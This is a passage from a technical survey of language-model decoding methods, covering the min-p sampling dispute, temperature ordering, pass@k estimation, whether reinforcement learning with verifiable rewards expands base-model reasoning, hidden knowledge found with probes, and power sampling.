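Min-p sampling uses the mask from contrastive decoding and DoLa but skips the subtraction and samples at random from the remaining tokens. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the similarity to Li and colleagues' mask and present min-p as a simpler, standalone method. They report that it improves the quality and variety of a model's text, especially at high temperatures.

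Min-p only removes tokens, so plain sampling at the same temperature could produce any text that min-p produces. Min-p can still make a good answer more likely, because the remaining tokens gain the probability of the removed ones. But greedy decoding and low temperatures also suppress unlikely tokens. Min-p would therefore suggest a hidden ability only if its best score beat the best score of every standard method at any temperature. If it only loses less accuracy than they do at a high temperature, a user could get the same benefit by lowering the temperature.

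### A cutoff that follows the model's confidence

Min-p has one setting, a fraction α between 0 and 1. A token v stays in the draw if

p(v) ≥ α × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token.

With α = 0.1, if the top token has a probability of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.09. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so at most one of them can pass, and usually none does. If the top token has a probability of only 0.05, the cutoff drops to 0.005, and more than a hundred tokens could pass.

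Top-p with p = 0.9 also keeps just the top token at the confident step, but it can keep many senseless tokens at the open one. Suppose 30 sensible tokens, each above the min-p cutoff, have a total probability of 0.60, and 4,000 senseless ones have 0.0001 each. Min-p keeps only the 30 sensible tokens. Top-p adds tokens until their probabilities total 0.90, so it also keeps 3,000 senseless ones, and a third of its draws come from them.

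Min-p can also be stricter than top-p when one token has most of the probability. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of five leading tokens at 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 8% and keeps only the first, discarding 20% of the probability.

### Temperature before or after the cut

Dividing the logits by a temperature T raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power 1/T. If temperature comes first, a token therefore stays when its original probability satisfies

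p(v) / p_max ≥ α^T

With α = 0.1, the required ratio is 0.1 at a temperature of 1, 0.01 at 2 and 0.001 at 3. Raising the temperature therefore loosens the cut and flattens the probabilities of the surviving tokens. If the cut is made before temperature is applied, the required ratio stays at 0.1 and temperature affects only the choice among the survivors.

The order in which min-p and temperature are applied can determine whether an unusual but useful opening is possible at all. In the toy model from the first section, "24" has a probability of 0.50 and "Let", which opens a correct calculation, has 0.03. Applying min-p first with α = 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.05, which removes "Let" at every temperature. Applying a temperature of 2 first changes the two probabilities to 0.348 and 0.085, so "Let" is above the new cutoff of 0.035.

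Nguyen and colleagues give a real example in which a model completing a sentence about rainbows assigns the next word, "light", a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4%. Top-p then raises it only to 38.2%, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and raises it to 80.9%. If min-p had been applied before the temperature change, only "light" would have remained.

Programs for running models differ in whether they apply temperature before or after the min-p cutoff. vLLM applies temperature first, whereas llama.cpp applies the cutoff first by default. Nguyen and colleagues give both orders for Hugging Face Transformers in different parts of their revised paper.

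La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, found that reversing the order changed the accuracy of seven models by at most four points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, but could change it much more at 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten-option multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0% at 1.3 when top-p followed the temperature change and 37.5% when top-p came first. With min-p, the scores in the same two orders were 39.5% and 43.5%.

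### The best score at any temperature

In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B at temperatures from 0.7 to 3. On GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, min-p scored 18.4% and top-p 0.7%. On GPQA at a temperature of 3, the scores were 24.6% and 0.5%. Gaps of this size disappear when each method may use its best temperature. The table below combines the paper's main results with its tests at lower temperatures:

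| Model and test | Greedy | Best top-p | Best min-p | Top-p at temperature 2 | Min-p at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GPQA | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPQA | 27.2% | 30.4% | 32.4% | 9.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.9% | 32.1% | 10.0% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPQA | 41.1% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 7.8% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Large, GPQA | not given | 40.2% | 38.2% | 21.2% | 27.5% |
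| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 39.4% | 40.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 84.9% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 0.1% | 52.1% |

This version of GPQA has 448 questions, so chance can easily move a score by two points. With Llama 3.1 8B, min-p beat top-p by a single question. Its largest lead was nine questions, with Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral Large scored higher with top-p.

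The high-temperature scores on GPQA also make min-p look better than it is. At a temperature of 3, Mistral-7B with min-p does no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Top-p scores far below that because the model no longer gives a usable answer. The paper also reports identical min-p scores on GSM8K for the 3B and 8B Llama models at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3 (75.44%, 52.08% and 2.50%), which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

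One result in the paper is well above greedy decoding. In a separate test of unusually strict cutoffs, Mistral-7B scored 44.1% on GSM8K with α = 0.7 and a temperature of 0.7, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding in the other table. With temperature applied first, that setting keeps only tokens at least 78% as probable as the top one, so it differs from greedy decoding only when the top tokens are nearly tied. It could hardly bring out an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. The score was also the best of 25 combinations, and the paper reports no greedy or top-p scores from the same test. In another of its experiments, top-p combined with top-k reached 41.8%.

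### Creative writing and human ratings

Most users who raise the temperature want more varied or surprising text, so creative writing is a more natural test for min-p than arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues report a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared stories that a small open model, openchat-3.5, wrote using min-p or top-p with stories it wrote under plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Min-p won 56.5% of the time at its best setting, a temperature of 1.5 with α = 0.1, and top-p won 51.3% at its best setting. Each figure has a margin of about 3.7 points.

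Here min-p leads at the best temperature, which the reasoning tests did not clearly show. But the same min-p setting had a win rate of only 52.9% in a second run with a different random seed. Correcting for story length lowered its win rate from 58.1% to 53.8%, just below top-p's best of 54.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate the quality and diversity of stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10, and kept the answers of 54 participants who passed attention checks. They originally reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in all settings. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the published data and found that a third of the ratings were for another method, plain sampling. Nguyen and colleagues had left these ratings out of their paper without saying so.

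The claim of consistent superiority rested on a single statistical test that pooled all the settings. Half of the settings used top-p at 0.1, which nearly always leaves one or two tokens and produced almost identical stories. Those stories had diversity ratings of about 2 out of 10, which pulled down top-p's average. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded these settings and ran 12 separate tests on the other half, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both measures at three temperatures.

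Five of the 12 comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance level. But 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result at that level even if no real difference exists. After the standard correction for multiple tests, only the comparison of quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant. Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the participants' written comments and found that more people preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

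Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study, which used full-length stories, new instructions and more common top-p settings. They had also found that their software cut off unlikely tokens before applying temperature in the first study, which reduces the difference between methods, so they reversed the order. This time the differences were large at high temperatures. At a temperature of 3, stories written with min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 for quality, compared with 1.2 for top-p and 1.0 for plain sampling.

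The change of order cannot explain all of this, because plain sampling cuts no tokens and its quality score at a temperature of 3 still fell from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. Nguyen and colleagues say that the first participants overlooked incoherent passages, and the new instructions told readers to penalise such passages. The software and the length of the stories also changed.

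Taking each method's highest rating at any setting gives a much closer contest:

| Study and measure | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, quality | 7.96 | 7.75 | 8.02 |
| First study, diversity | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| Second study, quality | 7.43 | 7.37 | 7.57 |
| Second study, diversity | 6.70 | 6.97 | 7.80 |

The standard errors range from about 0.15 to 0.4 points, so only the last row suggests a sizeable lead. Schaeffer and colleagues believe the 7.80 in that row is a mistake, because the published ratings for that setting average 5.80, but the revised paper still prints 7.80. If they are right, min-p's highest diversity score in the second study is 7.10, close to top-p's.

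### Why equal tuning matters

Trying more settings for one method gives it an advantage even if no setting is better than another. Suppose that every setting of every sampler has a true accuracy of 40% on GSM8K. With 1,319 test questions, a measured score typically differs from that by about 1.35 points. A researcher tries two settings of plain sampling, ten of top-p and twenty of min-p, and reports the best score for each method. If the errors are independent, the reported scores will average 40.8%, 42.1% and 42.5%. Min-p appears to win only because the researcher tried more settings of it. In practice, the effect is smaller because every setting is tested on the same questions, so the errors are not fully independent.

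The proportions in this example come from the creative-writing benchmark. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p was tested there with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. They also found that the original paper reported the higher of two win rates for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. The revised version reports the higher rate for top-p, 50.43% instead of 50.07%.

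To compare the methods fairly, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a sweep on GSM8K using nine models from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They tested 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. The sweep and a later rerun took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

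For every number of settings from 1 to 100, they then picked that many at random for each sampler, recorded the best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. Plain sampling offered fewer settings because only its temperature can vary. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other samplers. Schaeffer (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that the sampler made little difference in 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better in the other three.

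Nguyen and colleagues objected that the sweep had used a prompt format meant for Llama on every model. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied that format from a notebook Nguyen's team had published, but they reran the sweep with the standard format. The results were nearly the same, except that min-p now scored higher on two of 12 models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Schaeffer and colleagues later reported, in a note published with their code, that the testing software mishandles the prompt template of exactly these two models. They kept the old version of the software so that all their runs would stay comparable. They did not say whether the template problem produced min-p's lead, so the exception is hard to interpret.

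The sweep covered only one benchmark, and many of the models did best at low temperatures, where all the samplers behave alike. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly support a benefit from min-p at higher temperatures, but note that every method performs worse at those temperatures than at ordinary ones.

### What a high temperature breaks

Long answers suffer most from unlikely tokens because the risk builds up with every step. If each draw has a 1% chance of picking a senseless token, an answer of 212 tokens, the median length for GSM8K in La Rosa's tests, avoids all such tokens about 12% of the time. An answer of 398 tokens, the median for MMLU-Pro, avoids them about 2% of the time. A model can recover from some of these errors.

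La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models with between 1.7 and 12 billion weights at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Under plain sampling, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of six models by 17 to 38 points, while the other seven lost at most 10. The extra failures in those six models were mostly responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. Llama-3.1-8B's response to one accounting question began sensibly and ended in strings such as "Palette sediment conduit France called coaching".

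At a temperature of 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B finished only 19 of its 150 answers in the required form. Of those 19, 79% were correct, the same accuracy as greedy decoding on the same questions. The model could apparently still solve the problems but seldom reached the end of a solution.

The next table gives this model's MMLU-Pro scores, with temperature applied before the cut. Top-nσ, a newer sampler, keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

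| Method | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% |
| Min-p, α = 0.05 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

Min-p recovers most of the lost accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 and gains 11 points over plain sampling even at 1.0, a common default. Greedy decoding scores 54.0%, more than any entry in the table, so for this model min-p is recovering accuracy that random sampling had lost.

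La Rosa compared a truncation method with plain sampling 96 times, at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, on six models that kept their accuracy. The largest gain from truncation was 3.3 points, but each test had only 50 questions, so a true gain of up to nine points is still possible. All 50 MMLU-Pro questions in the main runs were about business, though raising the temperature caused similar losses on a broader set of questions in the three models La Rosa checked.

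### Newer samplers that ignore temperature

Several newer samplers fix the set of permitted tokens before temperature can change it. Temperature divides all logits by the same number, so it also shrinks their standard deviation in proportion, and top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that the standard deviation depends heavily on the thousands of irrelevant tokens in the vocabulary. Their method looks for a steep drop near the top of the list instead. It sorts the logits from highest to lowest and computes, for each position i:

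w(i) = (z(i) − z(i+1)) / (i × R)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest logits in the vocabulary. It cuts the list after the position with the largest w. Dividing by i favours drops near the top, and dividing by R cancels out any change of temperature. A fallback rule keeps more tokens when the logits are almost equal.

In tests on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct at a temperature of 10, accuracy fell to almost 0% with top-k, top-p and min-p, while the models still solved problems with Min-k and top-nσ. Few people would choose such a high temperature for mathematics. La Rosa points out that at a temperature of 1.0, Ding and colleagues' GSM8K scores for top-k, top-p and min-p are within a point of one another.

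A fixed cut can also rule out useful tokens at every temperature. In the toy model, the logits are 3.31, 2.61, 2.10, 1.34 and 0.49. The first drop gives the largest w, about 0.25, so Min-k keeps only "24". Top-nσ with n = 1 keeps "24" and "19". With either method, the model could never start with "3" or "Let", though a real vocabulary would give different cutoffs.

### The remaining dispute

In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing ratings and thanked Schaeffer and Kazdan for their comments. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, a figure that came from a text search with many false matches. The paper now lists 12 major projects that offer min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the popularity of these projects is little evidence of how many people use min-p. In a blog post, Schaeffer also criticises the changes for coming after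 peer review had ended.

Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that min-p consistently outperforms existing methods. They defend comparing methods at a fixed temperature by arguing that users normally choose a temperature first. This argument is reasonable for someone who wants a high temperature for its own sake, as a fiction writer might, but it doesn't apply to mathematics problems, where the user only wants the right answer and can choose whatever temperature gives it most often.

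The case for min-p is stronger when variety is useful. Nguyen and colleagues generated several GSM8K solutions per question with Mistral-7B, took a majority vote, and measured how much the correct solutions differed from one another. Min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than top-p. Unequal tuning cannot explain this result, because they tried 20 settings for each method. However, their measure of variety compares numerical representations of the texts, so it may count differences in wording as well as differences in method. Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep and La Rosa's tests do not contradict this finding, because they did not measure variety among solutions.

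## Drawing many answers from the same model

Repeated sampling means drawing many answers to the same question at an ordinary temperature and counting the correct ones. It is the simplest test of whether correct answers are already in the model's distribution, because it uses no second model and doesn't force the first token.

### Counting successes

If each draw is correct with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent draws is correct is:

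1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a 1% chance per draw appears at least once in 100 draws with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 draws.

Researchers don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy result. The standard estimator uses a larger number of answers, n, of which c are correct:

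pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and two are correct. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain neither correct answer, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over all questions.

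A run of failures is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a single success, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 0.3% per draw. In these experiments, "never solved" means only that no correct answer appeared within a given number of draws.

### How guessing inflates the count

Luck can raise pass@k as well as ability. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, but ten guesses include the right option with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A high pass@10 on a multiple-choice test is therefore very weak evidence of ability.

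Questions without answer options can have the same problem when k is large. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries and nearly all of them within 8,192. A real model doesn't guess uniformly. It can often rule out most of the numbers, which improves its chances, but it may also keep repeating the same wrong answer.

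Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in programming tasks, because a program is very unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by chance. In mathematics, someone has to read the working to tell whether a correct answer was a guess.

### Base models against their trained versions

Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. This sharply raises scores when the model gives one answer per problem. If training taught the model to solve new problems, it should stay ahead of the base model however many answers each gives, but if training only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up as the number of answers, k, grows.

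Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used six mathematics benchmarks, and tested other models on programming and on mathematics with images. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, drawing up to 1,024 answers per question. The trained versions led at k = 1. Within tens or hundreds of draws, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

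The same pattern developed during training. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
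| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

A single draw from the base model solves a tenth of the Omni-MATH problems, while 256 draws reach a correct final answer on more than two-thirds of them. Training closed only part of that gap, and by step 450 the trained model could no longer solve about 40 problems that the base model could.

The loss is less consistent than Yue and colleagues' summary suggests. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three of the six also scored higher on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, by at most 0.6 points. These differences are tiny, so they better support the claim that training added almost nothing at large k than the claim that it always lowers the score.

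On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. For two AIME problems, the base model also gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as the more probable of its own solutions.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain their results. They removed multiple-choice questions from the image tests, and also removed 12 AIME problems that the 7B base model could occasionally answer without any working. The AIME curves kept their shape. They then read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained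 model. Guessing therefore doesn't account for most of these solved problems, although the AIME sample is very small.

### Scoring the reasoning too

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion by checking the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. It uses the pass@k formula but replaces c with d, the number of samples in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

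Counting only correct answers reached by valid reasoning can lower the score substantially. If 20 of 1,024 samples reach the right answer but only two of them do so by valid reasoning, Pass@100 is about 87% and CoT-Pass@100 is about 19%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, at values of K up to 1,024. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each one several times. On plain pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, because the base model soon found valid solutions too. The trained model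 did not improve on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training on problems with whole-number answers.

The result depends heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, and the lead remained whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. But they count reasoning as correct only if it is complete, so a base model that skips steps it could have written out fails, as does one that reaches the right number by luck. Part of the lead may therefore reflect fuller explanations. Yue and colleagues' hand check also suggests this, because it found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare AIME successes, though it covered a smaller model and only a few problems.

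A model's score also depends on the rule for finding its final answer. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a correct answer in any boxed part of a model's solution, which raised the base model's score on every benchmark. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after brief training therefore probably comes from presenting answers better.

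### Problems the base model never solved

Ordinary reinforcement learning has an obvious difficulty with problems that a model always fails. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt by comparing it with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes the successful answer more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, which are the ones that would extend its range.

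ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to get further. It trains a model for much longer than usual, with safeguards that keep the model exploring. Liu's team reported new successes on tasks where the base model did poorly, notably two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, then tested two of the resulting 1.5B models with far more samples, between 1,024 and 16,384 per question depending on the benchmark. It found real but narrow gains. The first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest numbers of samples on a pattern puzzle, a box-moving task and one graph-colouring task. On a different graph-colouring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 12% for the model it started from, but both reached 100% within 2,048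 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it fell behind, scoring 30% against 40%.

Across about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since a question that a model solves once in 2,000 draws will count as solved in some runs and not in others, but chance alone would not produce so many more losses than gains. The AIME 2024 result is weaker evidence. The starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 draws and the first ProRL model solved 25, but with that many draws the comparison may largely measure how varied the guesses are.

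Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a cleaner success in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so no model could have seen it in training. On one family of 100 test puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below roughly 0.02%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family.

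That is hard to describe as drawing existing answers more often. But the model could learn from partial credit which failed programs were closer to working, and plain sampling provides no such feedback. Most mathematics problems also have no equivalent of a program that passes four tests out of ten.

### The dispute in 2026

Studies from 2026 have narrowed the disagreement. Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@k can hide genuine learning. During training, the model usually attempts each problem eight times. If even one attempt succeeds, the success rate is probably near one in eight, and the chance that 256 draws at that rate all fail is about 1 in 700 trillion. Further training on such a problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions, which leaves it unable to solve other problems.

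They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, penalising the failures directly, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Their full method matched the base model or beat it by a fraction of a point on three benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30.

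Solutions from a stronger model extend the range more reliably. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every k. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, needed far fewer solutions. In each of three rounds, they supplied solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of a model's range, then applied reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 across five models by 0.5 points, while this method raised it by 9.8, with at least part of the new ability coming from the stronger model.

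Models that use tools may be another exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 of 100 questions before training and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. They interpret this as a real expansion of what the model can do, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. On mathematics, the same model gained three questions and lost three.

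Other results resemble Yue and colleagues'. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Ring-Zero* (2026) covers a model with a trillion weights, far larger than the others. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This suggests that such training can extend a model's range, but that more training doesn't always extend it further.

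The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the question unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the base model's limit. That is a fair reading. On problems a model sometimes solves, the usual training mainly makes it solve them more often. In the clearest exceptions, the training included something extra, such as partial credit, a teacher's solutions or a deliberate focus on failures. If training mostly raises the probability of answers the model can already produce, a decoding algorithm might achieve some of the same effect without changing the weights. Power sampling, the subject of the next section, is an attempt to do this.

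### Knowledge that sampling misses

Guessing inflates pass@k, but sampling can also underestimate a model's abilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model encodes but does not produce. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions about who a person married, which company made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. Another language model marked the answers against the known fact.

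They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scored higher. They compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for "True" when the model has to judge the answer. The internal score comes from a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state and was trained on about 2,000 separate questions.

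The classifier ranked answers better than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The answers' probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" test in five and the classifier in all eight. Gemma had never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 draws.

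For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the classifier still ranked the correct answer first once the researchers added it to the list. No realistic amount of sampling would reveal that the model knew these answers.

Luck must account for some of the 9%, especially where there are few wrong candidates. Even a random order would put both Volvo answers on top one time in 15. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, so it does not purely reflect the model's own judgement. Its positive examples were answers the model had given by greedy decoding, which might have taught it to favour probable answers, but that bias would have lowered its scores for answers the model never gives. Recognising a name on a list is also easier than recalling it. Similarly, when Sok and colleagues forced the first token of an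 answer, models often completed answers they would not have begun.

### Producing an answer and recognising it

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how well different selection rules found the correct answer among the samples, averaged over the three models:

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 21.2% |
| Random choice from 1,000 samples | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
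| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Classifier on the hidden state | 23.7% |
| Classifier, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Answer key | 44.3% |

At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3% of the questions, but a majority vote chose the correct answer for only 22.0%, barely better than one greedy answer. The classifier, which used the model's internal state, raised that score by 1.7 points, less than a tenth of the gain from choosing with the answer key.

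More sampling often can't close this gap. Suppose the correct answer to a question comes up in 5% of draws and one particular wrong answer in 20%. A hundred draws have a 99.4% chance of including the correct answer, but a majority vote will almost always return the wrong one. With a thousand draws, the vote is even more likely to be wrong.

An outside checker, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs, can find the rare correct answer because it does not depend on how often the model gives it. But it has to be very accurate. If it accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is:

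p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

When f is 1% and the model is right 5% of the time, 84% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right only once in a thousand draws, the same checker accepts about ten wrong answers for every correct one, so only 9% of the accepted answers are correct. As the model's successes become rarer, more of the final accuracy comes from the checker. A later section discusses whether such rare successes should count as the model's ability.

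## Favouring answers that are probable as a whole: power sampling

Power sampling aims for the effect of reinforcement learning without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete answer to a power and sample answers in proportion to the result. They report that this nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics and often beats it on programming, and they conclude that base models can do much more than ordinary sampling shows.

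The method uses no second model, answer key or training data. It relies only on the probability the model assigns to a whole answer, so it can help only where correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones.

### The power distribution

For a question x and a complete answer y, the power distribution with exponent α is:

π(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over every possible answer. An exponent of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Karan and Du mostly use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This shift towards outputs that were already likely is called sharpening.

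A temperature of 0.25 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time, which gives a different result. Suppose a model writes only two-token texts and gives "ab" a probability of 0.4, "ba" 0.3 and "bb" 0.3:

| Text | Model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.612 |
| ba | 0.30 | 0.418 | 0.194 |
| bb | 0.30 | 0.418 | 0.194 |

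At a low temperature, the choice of the first token depends only on the first-token probabilities, 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for "b". Raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives "a" a 16% chance. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete text to the fourth power, then adds the results for texts that share a first token. This gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for "a" and 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 for "b", so power sampling starts with "a" 61% of the time. Texts starting with "b" are more probable in total, but that probability is split between two texts that are each less probable than "ab".

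Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the two methods differ by a single factor for each token. Under power sampling, the probability of a next token v is proportional to

p(v)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ p(continuation | v)^α

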